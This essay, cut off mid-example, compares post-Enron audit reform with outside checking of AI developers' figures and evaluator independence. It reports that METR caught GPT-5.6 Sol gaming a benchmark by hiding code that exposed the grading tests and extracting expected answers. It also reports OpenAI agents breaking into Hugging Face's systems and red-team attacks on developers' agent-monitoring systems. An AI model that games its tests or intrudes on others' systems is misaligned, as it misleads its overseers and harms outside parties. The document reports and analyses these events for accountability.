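The change to audit committees seems to have been real but incomplete. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed experienced auditors for a 2010 study. The auditors said committees were much more active and better informed than before the Act, but that managers still had a lot of influence over which audit firm the company hired or dismissed. A finance chief works with the auditors all year, while committee members meet them only a few times, so the committee naturally asks the finance chief how the audit is going.

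### What happens now when a firm's experts object

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not give an audit firm's accounting experts a veto. If a local office wanted to reject the advice of experts like Carl Bass and John Stewart today, the main obstacles would be the requirements to keep records and get a second partner's approval.

PCAOB standards require the audit team to record disagreements over significant accounting questions, including disagreements with experts it consulted, and to explain how it resolved them. Memos like those that wrongly recorded Bass as supporting the Raptors would break that rule. An inspector who read an accurate file would see that the experts had objected.

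Before the Act, Andersen already had a second partner review its Enron work, but that review did not stop the Raptors. Congress made the review compulsory by telling the PCAOB to require a second partner's "review and approval" of each audit report, as quoted in Tax Notes' *PCAOB Announces SEC Approval of Auditing Standard*. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the firm cannot issue its opinion until the reviewer agrees. The reviewer must also look at whether the team consulted experts on difficult matters and what they concluded.

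The reviewer usually works for the same firm, though, and shares its interest in keeping the client. In *Engagement Quality Review*, PCAOB staff found that reviewers now get involved earlier. They also saw some signs of better audits after the standard took effect, but said their evidence could not show that the standard was the cause.

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, plans a formal process for audit firms to consult the PCAOB's staff on complex or novel auditing issues, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*. This could help an audit team that wants outside advice, but a team that already knows its own firm's experts disapprove may prefer not to ask.

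### The outside reviewer the PCAOB dropped

A newer standard, QC 1000, covers how an audit firm supervises itself. The firm has to identify what could make its audits go wrong, take steps against those risks, and evaluate every year whether the steps work. QC 1000 replaces standards that the profession wrote for itself and that the PCAOB had kept on an interim basis since 2003 (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of QC 1000*, 2024). Firms report their evaluations to the PCAOB on a non-public form (PCAOB, 2024), so investors will not see them.

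The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and set it to take effect in December 2025. It postponed the standard by a year, then relaxed it in September 2026. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*), and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

The most important change removed the 2024 version's requirement that firms auditing more than 100 public companies appoint at least one independent person to review the firm's judgement of its own quality controls. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, had listed several unanswered questions at the time, including what would happen if that person disagreed with the firm (Peirce, 2024). It was a good question, because Andersen's experts could do little when the people they advised were free to proceed anyway.

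Firms complained that qualified people were hard to find. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents the audit industry, listed the role among the parts of QC 1000 that were causing practical difficulties. Logothetis had a more basic objection. The audit firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer, and could also remove them, so the reviewer might protect the relationship instead of challenging the firm (Ho, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*).

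Auditors have the same conflict with the companies they audit. Logothetis thought that a reviewer could be a true safeguard only if someone independent controlled the reviewer's appointment and pay, and that this would be hard to arrange for private firms. The PCAOB therefore dropped the reviewer. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, had argued for keeping some form of independent challenge, partly because private equity firms are buying into audit firms and may add to the commercial pressure on them.

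George Botic, the only member left from the previous board, would have preferred to keep the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies each. He noted that those firms' clients account for about 82 percent of the US stock market's value (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). He doubted that cost was a serious problem for firms of that size, but he voted for the changes.

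### A limit on depending on one client

The international code of ethics for accountants puts a number on fee dependence. The threshold is 15 percent of the audit firm's total fees, and it applies to audits of listed companies and other organisations in which the public has a large stake:

- After two years in a row above 15 percent, the firm must tell the client's board or audit committee. It must also consider having an accountant from outside the firm review the audit before it signs the second year's opinion.
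- After five years in a row, it must resign as auditor unless there is a compelling public interest reason to stay.

This limit protects against a small firm depending on one big client. It would not have affected Andersen, because Enron paid it $52 million, and 15 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue was about $1.4 billion a year.

The pressure at Andersen fell mostly on the Houston office and on Duncan. The code also recognises an office's or partner's dependence on one client as a threat, and it suggests that a partner's pay should not depend much on one client's fees. But it sets no percentage for an office or a partner, so the firm has to decide when the dependence is too great.

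### Did audits get better?

Managers seem to have found it harder to adjust the accounts after 2002. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that earnings management through accruals increased steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell. But managers then used other methods more often, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An auditor has no reason to object to a real discount, so profits could still mislead investors even when the accounts followed the rules.

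It is also unclear how much of the fall in accruals was due to the Act, because at about the same time Andersen collapsed, prosecutors charged well-known executives, and managers and auditors saw what a scandal could do to them.

Restatements don't clearly show whether the Act worked either. They rose for several years after it passed, peaked in 2006 and then declined. The rise could mean that accounts were getting worse, or that auditors had begun to catch errors they used to miss.

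DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the next auditor. If the prospect of inspection drove out the weakest firms, the PCAOB improved the market partly by discouraging bad auditors from staying in it.

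The best evidence comes from outside the United States. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States, but for years some governments, including China's, would not let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed less earnings management. All these companies had to follow American rules, so the difference suggests that the possibility of inspection itself mattered. But the countries that kept inspectors out also differed from the others in other ways, and a study of this kind can only partly adjust for those differences.

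### What inspectors look for

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes a report on each. The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that inspectors thought the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed.

The combined rates for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have moved a great deal. The figures up to 2024 are in Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*:

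| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The 2025 rate covers 256 audits, 64 at each firm. Deloitte and EY each had three deficient audits, and KPMG had eight. Smaller firms did much worse, with rates of 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 39 percent in 2024. The PCAOB inspects audits of brokerage firms separately, and it found faults in 66 percent of those it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

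A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts contain a material error, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. An auditor can skip a test on accounts that happen to be correct. The deficiency rates also do not describe audits in general, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk. If it picks easier audits one year, the rate can fall even if audits have not improved.

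Inspections of this kind are better suited to a failure like WorldCom than to one like Enron. An inspector who opened Andersen's file on WorldCom would have found that the auditors did very little testing of capital spending and had no access to the ledger. The file on Enron's Raptors would have shown plenty of work, and to find fault with it the inspector would have had to decide that Andersen's accounting judgement was wrong.

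### Is the latest improvement real?

The drop from 20 to 8 percent in one year has made some observers suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that it was due to chance at about 1 in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 28 percent in 2024 and then to 5 percent. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement, but it offered no explanation for this one.

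The post also cites the reports' dates. In 2025, the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day. In 2026, it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Audit firms see a draft and can ask the board to change it, so the delays could mean that the board removed findings its inspectors had made. The post describes this as speculation, since the law keeps these exchanges secret.

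The odds show that something changed, but not what. Real improvement could explain some of the fall, and so could a different choice of audits to inspect. The post starts its trend in 2022, when the rate was unusually high. Compared with the 12 percent of 2020, 8 percent looks less extraordinary. Investors can't tell better audits from softer inspections, which makes the rate much less useful to them.

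### Three failures under the new system

KPMG tried to get around the inspections by finding out in advance which audits the PCAOB would choose. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. More leaks followed, some from a current PCAOB employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG. Senior KPMG staff then went back over the files of the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

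The affair shows that KPMG took inspections seriously enough to cheat on them. It also exposed a gap in the Act, which under Section 206 made some auditors wait before joining a client but did not stop an audit firm from hiring the people who inspected it.

EY's failure at Wirecard, a German payments company, involved more basic audit work. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in Asia, probably did not exist, and it soon filed for insolvency. According to the *Financial Times*, EY had for years accepted documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance directly. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate international fraud, much as Andersen had said about WorldCom. In 2023 the German regulator fined EY €500,000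 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other major clients.

Sarbanes-Oxley did not apply to Wirecard, so the case is not evidence against that law. But European law was stricter in some ways. Since 2016 it has generally required large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, and it caps the non-audit services they can buy from their auditor at 70 percent of the audit fee. A direct request to the bank could have exposed the missing cash, whatever other services EY sold to Wirecard.

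BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm with hundreds of clients, operated under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings. The firm's staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm had skipped the second partner's review on many audits. It paid a $12 million penalty, its owner paid $2 million, and the SEC permanently banned both from auditing public companies.

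BF Borgers had no client important enough to pressure it the way Enron pressured Andersen's Houston office. It seems to have made money by selling cheap audits and not doing the work. PCAOB inspectors had found serious problems at the firm, yet it kept its clients until the SEC stepped in. Companies that only want a signature may not leave an auditor over a bad inspection report.

### The PCAOB under pressure

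In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that part. But the SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, so the SEC could change the organisation without new legislation.

The board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins. The SEC later cut the PCAOB's budget by nearly 10 percent and the chair's pay by 52 percent, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026, the SEC replaced every board member except Botic. Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

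Logothetis, the new PCAOB chairman, worked at EY for forty years until he retired in 2019. That experience taught him how audits work, and there is no evidence that he influenced EY's inspection report. But the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of decisions about their old firms.

The PCAOB's work is changing as well:

- Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate on firms' quality control systems, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*.
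- In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close the office that speaks for investors, as Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reports.
- The SEC is setting up its own group to investigate auditors, which may take over much of the PCAOB's enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

The new SEC group may be an improvement because the SEC can act in public. The PCAOB has to keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant says firms drag them out for years to delay the bad publicity.

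Inspecting quality control systems carries more risk. It saves work, because a good system should produce good audits across the firm. But if the PCAOB reads more of a firm's policies and fewer of its audit files, it could miss a team that ignores the policies. Andersen took a similar risk when it relied on WorldCom's controls.

### Too expensive or too weak?

Most complaints about the Act's cost concern Section 404. In 2003 the SEC estimated that reporting on internal controls would cost the average company $91,000 a year, excluding the cost of the auditor's check. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies that also needed that check put the total at more than $2 million a year, even after regulators had simplified the requirements.

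A cost of $2 million is negligible for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could be most of a small company's profit. Critics argue that costs like these discourage companies from selling shares to the public, though the number of listed US companies had been falling since the late 1990s, before the Act passed. Congress and the SEC have since exempted many smaller companies from the auditor's check. Nobody can count the frauds that the Act prevented, but its defenders argue that the frauds at Enron and WorldCom cost investors tens of billions of dollars, so preventing even one of that size would pay for many years of extra auditing.

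The opposite complaint is that the law was expensive and still left the main conflict of interest in place. An audit firm can still lose a client by refusing to approve its accounts, and a partner can still lose the audit that gives him his standing in the firm. Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Section 207 only ordered a study. The study concluded in 2003 that compulsory changes might not be the best way to improve audits, because a new auditor has to learn the company's business. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and later dropped it.

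Both complaints can be true, since Section 404 can be too expensive for a small company while the rules on hiring and paying auditors are too weak for a large one. Changing who pays would not necessarily cost much, because someone has to pay for the audit anyway. Deciding who would choose the auditor and keep it honest is harder, and the Gujarat experiment handled this with random assignment and re-checks.

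Congress did solve the payment problem for the inspector, the PCAOB. Public companies must fund it through a fee based on their market value, and a company that dislikes an inspection cannot withhold its share. But the events of 2025 and 2026 show that the PCAOB is still not independent of the SEC, which can cut its budget and replace its board.

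## Who checks the figures AI developers report, and who pays the checkers?

An American company that sells shares to the public must have an outside firm audit its profits. AI developers publish figures that governments and investors take seriously, such as how much of their research AI now does, but they mostly calculate these figures themselves. Outside groups test the models and review some of the developers' claims about risk. The best known, a nonprofit called METR, takes no money from AI companies. But it needs their permission to see anything that isn't public, and its agreements with OpenAI have let the company block some of METR's conclusions.

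### How Anthropic measured Claude's share of its research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the figure below 1 percent in February, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1 percent in March.

Anthropic went through internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate how much of the work AI had done. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress:

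- At AL0, people do the work without AI.
- At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely.
- At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic counts this as "leading".
- At AL5, AI works with no human involvement. Anthropic put none of its research at this level.

The 26 percent depends heavily on where the rater draws the line between AL3 and AL4. Anthropic rated more than 90 percent of its work at AL3 or above, so at least 64 percent was at AL3. A more generous rater who moved a tenth of that work up a level would raise the figure to about 32 percent, while a stricter one who moved a quarter of the AL4 work down would lower it to under 20 percent. Someone reading a Slack thread has to decide whether a researcher was "directing" Claude or "supervising" it, and two honest raters could easily disagree.

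Epoch's scale is also new. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks, drawn from published research and brainstorming. It calls the list a "best first attempt" and asks for corrections. An outside organisation designed the scale, but Anthropic applied it to records that outsiders could not see.

Anthropic published similar figures at the same time. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, which does lower the safety share. But readers can't tell whether the week was typical or how Anthropic classified the rest of the work.

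Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the index the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. That may well be right. If Anthropic rated the work the same way each time, a few doubtful ratings can't explain a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in about six months. The trend is probably more reliable than the exact level.

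### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

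The definition doesn't give a success rate, so a system that "can" carry out such tasks might complete them one time in five or nearly every time. It also doesn't limit how much help a person may give. OpenAI disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours. That fits the words "under human direction", but many readers would expect an intern to need less help with a day's work.

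To estimate success rates, OpenAI had an AI system read the records of its researchers' coding agents and judge whether each task had succeeded. The estimate left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable if those tasks succeeded about as often as the others. But if people tend to abandon failing tasks without saying so, more of the uncertain tasks will be failures, and leaving them out makes the agents look better.

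Some of OpenAI's other figures measure effort. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful raises both numbers. OpenAI was fairly open about such problems. It called its measurements preliminary, warned that counts of code are hard to interpret, and noted that researchers had more computing power for experiments than the year before.

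Even so, OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. An outsider could verify all the numbers it published and still not know whether OpenAI had met the goal.

### What a share of code measures

Developers also report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its software at over 80 percent in May 2026. Alphabet has said that AI generates 50 percent of new code at Google. These figures are easier to collect than a rating of research, because a company's software tools record who or what wrote each change.

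The meaning of these figures is much less clear. A programmer might write a 10-line fix that took two days to find, while Claude writes 990 lines of routine tests in a few minutes. Claude would then have written 99 percent of the code but might have done almost none of the difficult work. The figures also change as people repeat them. The figure in The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, is higher than the one in Anthropic's essay.

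Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. That is right, and it is why the lack of an outside check matters. Surveys of staff are a poor substitute. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower.

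Readers will also find it hard to guess which way a developer would want to skew these figures. A developer may want its AI to look powerful because it hopes to sell shares at a high price, or harmless because it fears regulation, and it can want both at once. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the true figure is lower.

### One model, three scores

METR produces one of the most widely quoted figures about AI from outside the companies. Its "50 percent time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

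METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In its trial submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and it published the result for each choice:

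| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded 40 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the cheating attempts, the model succeeded on four of six, or 67 percent, and its horizon is longer than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is longer still. METR has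 few very long tasks, so a handful of results on them can change the estimate substantially.

A model that steals the answer has not done the task, so METR normally counts the attempt as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if there had been no loophole, and in that case counting a failure understates what it can do. Leaving out these attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed or succeeded, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

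The choice also changes how the model ranks. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos model. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Someone could promote the model with the higher number or play it down with the lower one without lying. METR guarded against this by having a standard rule before it saw the results and by publishing the alternatives.

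METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that OpenAI's model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

### What METR needs from the developers

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

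METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning developers let it run their models without paying. With $71 million in new commitments, it could presumably pay for a good deal of ordinary use if it had to. But it can't buy the other things OpenAI supplied for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, such as the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and accounts of incidents inside the company. A developer can stop providing these at any time.

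OpenAI provided them under a non-disclosure agreement, and its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would look only for confidential information, and it did not change any conclusions because of their review. But it told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carries the same notice.

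METR worked under more difficult conditions in the summer of 2026, when it and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

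OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

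This is unusually candid, and it is the best evidence that a verifier can feel pressure without being paid. METR had no fee to lose, but a harsh report might have put its future access at risk and made every developer less willing to give any evaluator access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR has criticised Anthropic publicly despite this pressure. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR doubted the company's use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic planned changes to its report before the final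 version of the review, apparently in response to the first. METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what it thought of the report before and after the changes.

METR has tested the developers' defences too. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise that it carried out with Redwood at OpenAI. It found new weaknesses at both companies. Its willingness to publish them suggests that it wasn't only trying to please its hosts, but outsiders can't know what criticism it softened or left out.

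METR got better terms for another project, in which it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they "had no editorial control" over the public report, according to METR's text as reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, which lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

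### Verifiers with other sources of money

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, so developers can't threaten its budget. But it has no legal power to demand access to models, and it tests new ones before release with developers' consent.

Irregular is a private company that tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. It sells this testing and other security services to the developers, so it has a direct financial reason to keep them happy. In 2025 it raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, so one of Irregular's main owners profits if OpenAI does well. But Irregular's customers also have good reason to want honest answers, since a developer that underestimates its model's hacking ability could suffer an expensive disaster. That makes Irregular's private advice more trustworthy than a public certificate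 from it would be.

Apollo Research looks for signs that AI models deceive their users. Developers have often reported its findings in system cards, the documents they release with new models. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed in a system card that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic deserves credit for including this, but as the publisher it decided how to present Apollo's advice.

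Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic used, gets most of its money from donations. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. The connection is remote, and nobody has shown that it affected Epoch's work. But even a charity's money can come from a developer's investors, because many of the rich people who care about AI safety also invested in AI companies.

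### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch has also done paid work for a developer, and in one case disclosed it late. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

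OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to a small set, which Epoch held back for checking. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the funding before the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors.

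In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But a developer that owns the problems and has the answers can't easily prove that it earned its score honestly.

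Disclosing the money earlier would have warned readers to be careful, but OpenAI would still have had most of the answers. Holding back the solutions to some problems was more useful, because it let Epoch compare the model's results on those problems with its results on the ones OpenAI had answers to. A list of donors also wouldn't reveal a case like this by itself, since OpenAI was buying a benchmark rather than donating.

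### Who may publish what

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. Reuters later reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

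Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions if it already knew them. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information, but not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

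The fear about secrets has some basis. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR had for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Anthropic also argues that some of what evaluators need to see could help malicious actors. But a fact such as how much computing power a company used for training can be both a trade secret and a reason to worry about the model.

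One safeguard under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. Another idea was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, which could make staff less willing to speak openly. METR, by contrast, proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private.

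On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

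| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | Nobody named |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second level | METR |

At the upper two levels, an evaluator can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is much better than the terms METR had with OpenAI in June. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices.

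Reviewers at the first level have a conflict of interest, because the company they review decides whether to promote them. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio may still do an excellent job.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it for money or operations. The company's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 of its staff would train to use Claude in their work for clients. Accenture could pass the test because it is so large that it surely doesn't depend on Anthropic. But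 it still has a business relationship to protect, which the test doesn't cover unless it amounts to dependence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board and has no financial stake in it, may also request an outside review of the risk reports, and could choose the reviewer without asking the company's managers. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he thought it should request one next time. METR did review two sections of that report in October and November, but under an arrangement with Anthropic.

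### What developers must do and what they have promised

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attacks and document the work, but they may do this themselves. The European Commission can run its own evaluation if it needs to, demand access to the model and appoint independent experts.

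A code of practice under the Act adds that developers should bring in qualified outside evaluators. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft for yearly independent audits from 2030. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach after amendments in 2026.

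Two other California bills dealt with the verifiers themselves. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. That protection would make certificates valuable to developers, giving them a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill's main safeguard was the attorney general's power to withdraw approval from lax certifiers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help buyers check an auditor's record, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

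In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators and to take three other measures. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text doesn't explain how the reviews should work, so each company can choose its reviewer and negotiate what that reviewer may see and publish. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for stricter conditions that the accord doesn't require, including that evaluators control their own findings and have protection from retaliation.

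## Which of Andersen's failures could recur in AI verification, and what would prevent them?

Andersen's Houston office depended on a single client, Enron. It sold Enron advice on deals it later audited, and it overruled the firm's own accounting experts. At WorldCom, Andersen let the company deny it access to the ledger and relied on the company's controls. All of these failures could recur when outsiders check AI developers' figures. The evidence that they are already recurring is strongest for access, which developers still control, and weakest for fees, partly because METR takes no money from developers. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem.

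### A verifier with five clients

Enron brought in about half a percent of Andersen's revenue. A firm that audited only the leading AI developers could never spread its income that widely, because there are too few of them.

Here is a hypothetical case, using the earlier formula in which giving in to a client pays when r × q > p × L. A verifier has five clients that are worth the same to it, and one of them wants it to approve a false figure. Assume that:

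- refusing would certainly lose that client, so r = 1;
- the client is worth one unit of future profit, so q = 1;
- the other four clients would leave if anyone discovered the false approval, so L = 4;
- the verifier knows that the figure is false and cares only about money.

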